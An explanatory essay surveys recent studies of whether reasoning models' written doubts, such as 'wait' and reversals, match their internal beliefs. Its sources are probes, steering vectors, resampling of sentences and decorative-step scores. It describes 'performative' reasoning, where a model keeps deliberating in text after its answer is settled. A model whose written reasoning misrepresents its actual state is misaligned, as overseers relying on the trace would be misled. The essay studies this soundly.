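In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer from the beginning of its trace. They gave four-option multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They made one prediction with a probe that combined the hidden states of all tokens so far in the trace, and another by interrupting the model and forcing it to pick an option. For a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the option the model was leaning toward, or none if the text showed no clear leaning. The probe was trained to predict the model's own final answer, right or wrong, so unlike a probe of correctness, it can't show whether the model recognises its errors.

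The easy questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge that mostly requires recall. On these, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while Gemini had to read much more of it. When R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer a chance of over 90% from the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three predictions started poor and improved more gradually.

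To measure the difference, the researchers compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose over a trace. A gap near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the other method gained accuracy:

| Model and test | Probe compared with Gemini | Forced answer compared with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
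| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is large for R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS. The probes were trained only on MMLU, so they may have worked less well on the harder test, but the forced answers, which needed no training, show the same pattern. Model size also matters. On MMLU, the probe for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters started near chance, presumably because the model knew fewer of the answers.

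Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model keeps deliberating in writing after its answer is settled. They point out that a reward for the final answer doesn't encourage a model to show early which answer it is leaning towards, although the word "performative" suggests pretence. The extra text may also help, since stopping early lost some accuracy. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, presumably at other thresholds.) If the full traces were right 90% of the time, keeping 97% of that accuracy would mean about a quarter more errors.

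### Whether reversals go with wavering

In another MMLU trace, R1's text and its belief changed together. The question was what a print statement outputs in Python 3. At first the probe predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38 R1 noted that the syntax differs in Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

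To find out whether this was typical, the researchers had Gemini mark every step in which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They classed a response as high-confidence if the probe gave the final answer at least a 90% chance at every step. Such reversals were about half as common in these responses:

| Model, on MMLU | High-confidence responses | Reversals per 100 steps in these | Reversals per 100 steps in the rest |
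|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 124 of 514 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

These figures support a weaker claim than the abstract of *Reasoning Theater*, which states that reversals occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief. Together with the overall rates of 3.8 and 8.9 per 100 steps, they imply that about 15% of R1's reversals and 10% of GPT-OSS's came from high-confidence responses, which contained only about 28% and 16% of the models' steps. Finding a reversal in R1's text therefore raises the chance that the response was not high-confidence from 72% to 85%. The other responses did not all contain large shifts. They include any response in which the probe's confidence starts below 90%, even if it then rises smoothly.

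As with probes of correctness, the difficulty of the question could explain the link. A stricter test is whether confidence and wording change at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of 20 points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. On MMLU, GPT-OSS wrote a second thought within ten steps of such a shift in 59% of cases, compared with 35% when there was no shift, and R1 showed a similar difference. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 showed no clear link, and GPT-OSS wrote second thoughts less often near a shift. The results also depended on how many steps were allowed between the two and how large a shift had to be to count. A written second thought is thus some evidence that the model was unsure during the response, but poor evidence that its answer changed at that sentence.

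### Doubts before an answer and checks after it

Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of reflections are confirmatory, but they counted only what comes after a complete answer. Boppana and colleagues counted changes of course anywhere in the trace. Kang's finding therefore doesn't rule out the idea that reversals express real uncertainty, because a model can be uncertain while it searches and then keep repeating itself once it has found an answer.

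Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model stated about five to nine times on average. After any statement of an answer except the last, the model wrote a word such as "wait" or "but" at least half the time.

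A written doubt may have an internal cause even when the model returns to the same answer. Cheng and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence after each stated answer, and computed a steering vector from the difference between the hidden states for high and low ratings. Subtracting this vector raised the probability of a revision marker as the next word by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points. The effect is notable because the vector came from confidence ratings rather than examples of backtracking.

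Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, separated the two uses of "wait" by position. They cut traces at many points and measured the probability of the correct answer at each, which often jumped. They call a "wait" before the largest jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". They compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B: R1-32B, which learned from about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B, which learned from only about 1,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks, but a rethink in R1-32B was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points. The labels depend only on position, so they can't show that a "wait" caused the jump.

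### Resampling a sentence

The influence of a sentence can be tested by removing it and letting the model continue without it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had a distilled 14B model continue its traces 100 times from just before each sentence $S$ and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they kept only the continuations in which the replacement sentence $T$ had a different meaning. They then computed

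$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

where $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers with the sentence and $p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)$ is the distribution without it. They studied 20 traces on ten MATH problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt influenced the answer more than those that did calculations or recalled facts.

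One problem is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20. Its chance of reaching the right answer declines through sentence 12, where it decides to recheck, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where it starts converting the number to decimal. The conversion leads to 19, which is correct because the first 6 needs only three bits. The model then repeats its arithmetic and works out why 20 was wrong. The new method improved its chances more than the decision to recheck did, and the later checks only confirmed the result.

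This experiment left out everything written after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. That excluded much of the text in which Kang and colleagues found confirmations, so the two results are compatible. Resampling can also underestimate a sentence's influence, because a model may write the same idea again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this by measuring what happens when the idea is absent from the entire trace.

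### Steps that can go without loss

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, kept each step but slightly changed its numbers. They then made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer had changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The True-Thinking Score averages the size of the two effects:

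$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac12\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\big)$$

If altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 in the intact trace and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the changed one, the score is the average of the two drops, 0.105. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

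Some self-checks also had no effect on the model's answer. The researchers corrupted the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and in some cases the model still followed the corrupted numbers. Steering the model's hidden states made it use the check in at most 51% of these cases.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on its own shortened traces. Its average MATH solution shrank from 732 tokens to 488 with no loss of accuracy. That is a reduction of one third, although the paper gives it as 66%.

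A low score doesn't prove that a step was useless, because the test makes the model answer right after it. Bogdan and colleagues found that forcing an immediate answer didn't reveal the importance of sentence 13 in the binary problem, since the calculation it started took many more sentences. A doubt that leads the model to a better approach could look decorative for the same reason.

### Banning "wait" and adding it

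If a model needed words like "wait" to check its work, banning them should make it less accurate. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented models from writing "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and similar words. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B used 31% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. Qwen3-32B used 14% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.4%. Each change in accuracy amounts to less than one problem out of 30.

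The models could still check their work without these words. In one shortened solution, Qwen3-32B discarded a false root and tested its result in both original equations.

Distilled models seemed to depend more on the words. Three Qwen3 models trained by distillation, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training method, but these models were also smaller, so size could explain it too. Hwang and colleagues provide some support for the training explanation. When they suppressed "wait", "alternatively", "but", "in" and "if", the distilled R1-32B fell from 81.0% to 77.3% over three benchmarks.

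Adding the word "Wait" to a model's reasoning can also improve its answers. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, appended it whenever their 32B model tried to stop reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. A later analysis, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), found the effect inconsistent. The model improved with the fourth "Wait" and got worse with the fifth, and its answer often stayed the same. The researchers added the word whether or not the model was uncertain, so a "wait" can prompt a useful check without reflecting any earlier doubt.

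Cheng and colleagues compared the effects of changing a model's text and changing its hidden states. They took cases where a model had stated an answer and then backtracked, and replaced the sentence stating the answer with a more confident one. This made little difference to the probability that a revision marker came next, while adding the confidence vector to the hidden states cut it by about half or more. But appending an extra confident sentence made the models finish their reasoning soon afterwards more often than adding the vector did. Both the wording of a trace and the model's hidden states can therefore affect whether it stops.

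### Whether a reader can tell which doubts matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text shows which steps are important. They measured a step's influence as its advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the chance that the model reaches its eventual answer from the text $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance after adding step $a$. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the chance didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The sentences look much alike, except that the second names a specific place to look.

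Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential, and fewer were when the model used its thinking mode. In correct solutions, expressions of doubt were among the steps most likely to be consequential.

The measure would miss corrections by a very reliable model. Suppose a model makes a mistake but then fixes it in 95 of 100 continuations. Its chance of success is already 95% before it writes "wait", so writing the word can raise that chance by at most five percentage points, even if every correction depends on it.

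The best language models at picking out the consequential steps from the text scored only a ninth to a sixth of the score achievable given measurement noise. Judges fine-tuned for the task reached about half of the achievable score on wrong solutions, but only 10% to 20% on right ones. People might do better, but the researchers didn't test them. In contrast, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that probes can distinguish important steps from removable ones, even before the model writes the steps that follow.

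A written doubt is weak evidence that the model was uncertain at some point in its response. It is more informative while the model is still searching for an answer than after it has given a complete one, and probably more so if it names a specific fault or starts a new method. On its own, it doesn't show that the model was about to change its answer.

The strength of this evidence depends on the model. GPT-OSS wrote more reversals per 100 steps in its high-confidence responses (5.3) than R1 did in responses that were not high-confidence (4.5), so the same number of reversals could mean different things in different models. Cheng and colleagues also measured how far the hidden states at each stated answer lay along the confidence direction, and compared this with whether the model then stopped. The correlation was 0.49 for Olmo 3 and 0.64 for Qwen3, both trained with reinforcement learning,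 but zero for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

The relationship between written doubts and changes of belief can change even within a single model. Kou and colleagues found that "wait" became more frequent and more closely tied to errors as OLMo-3 trained. To track the relationship, researchers would have to measure how often a model writes doubts when its answer is settled and when it is not, and repeat the measurement after further training.
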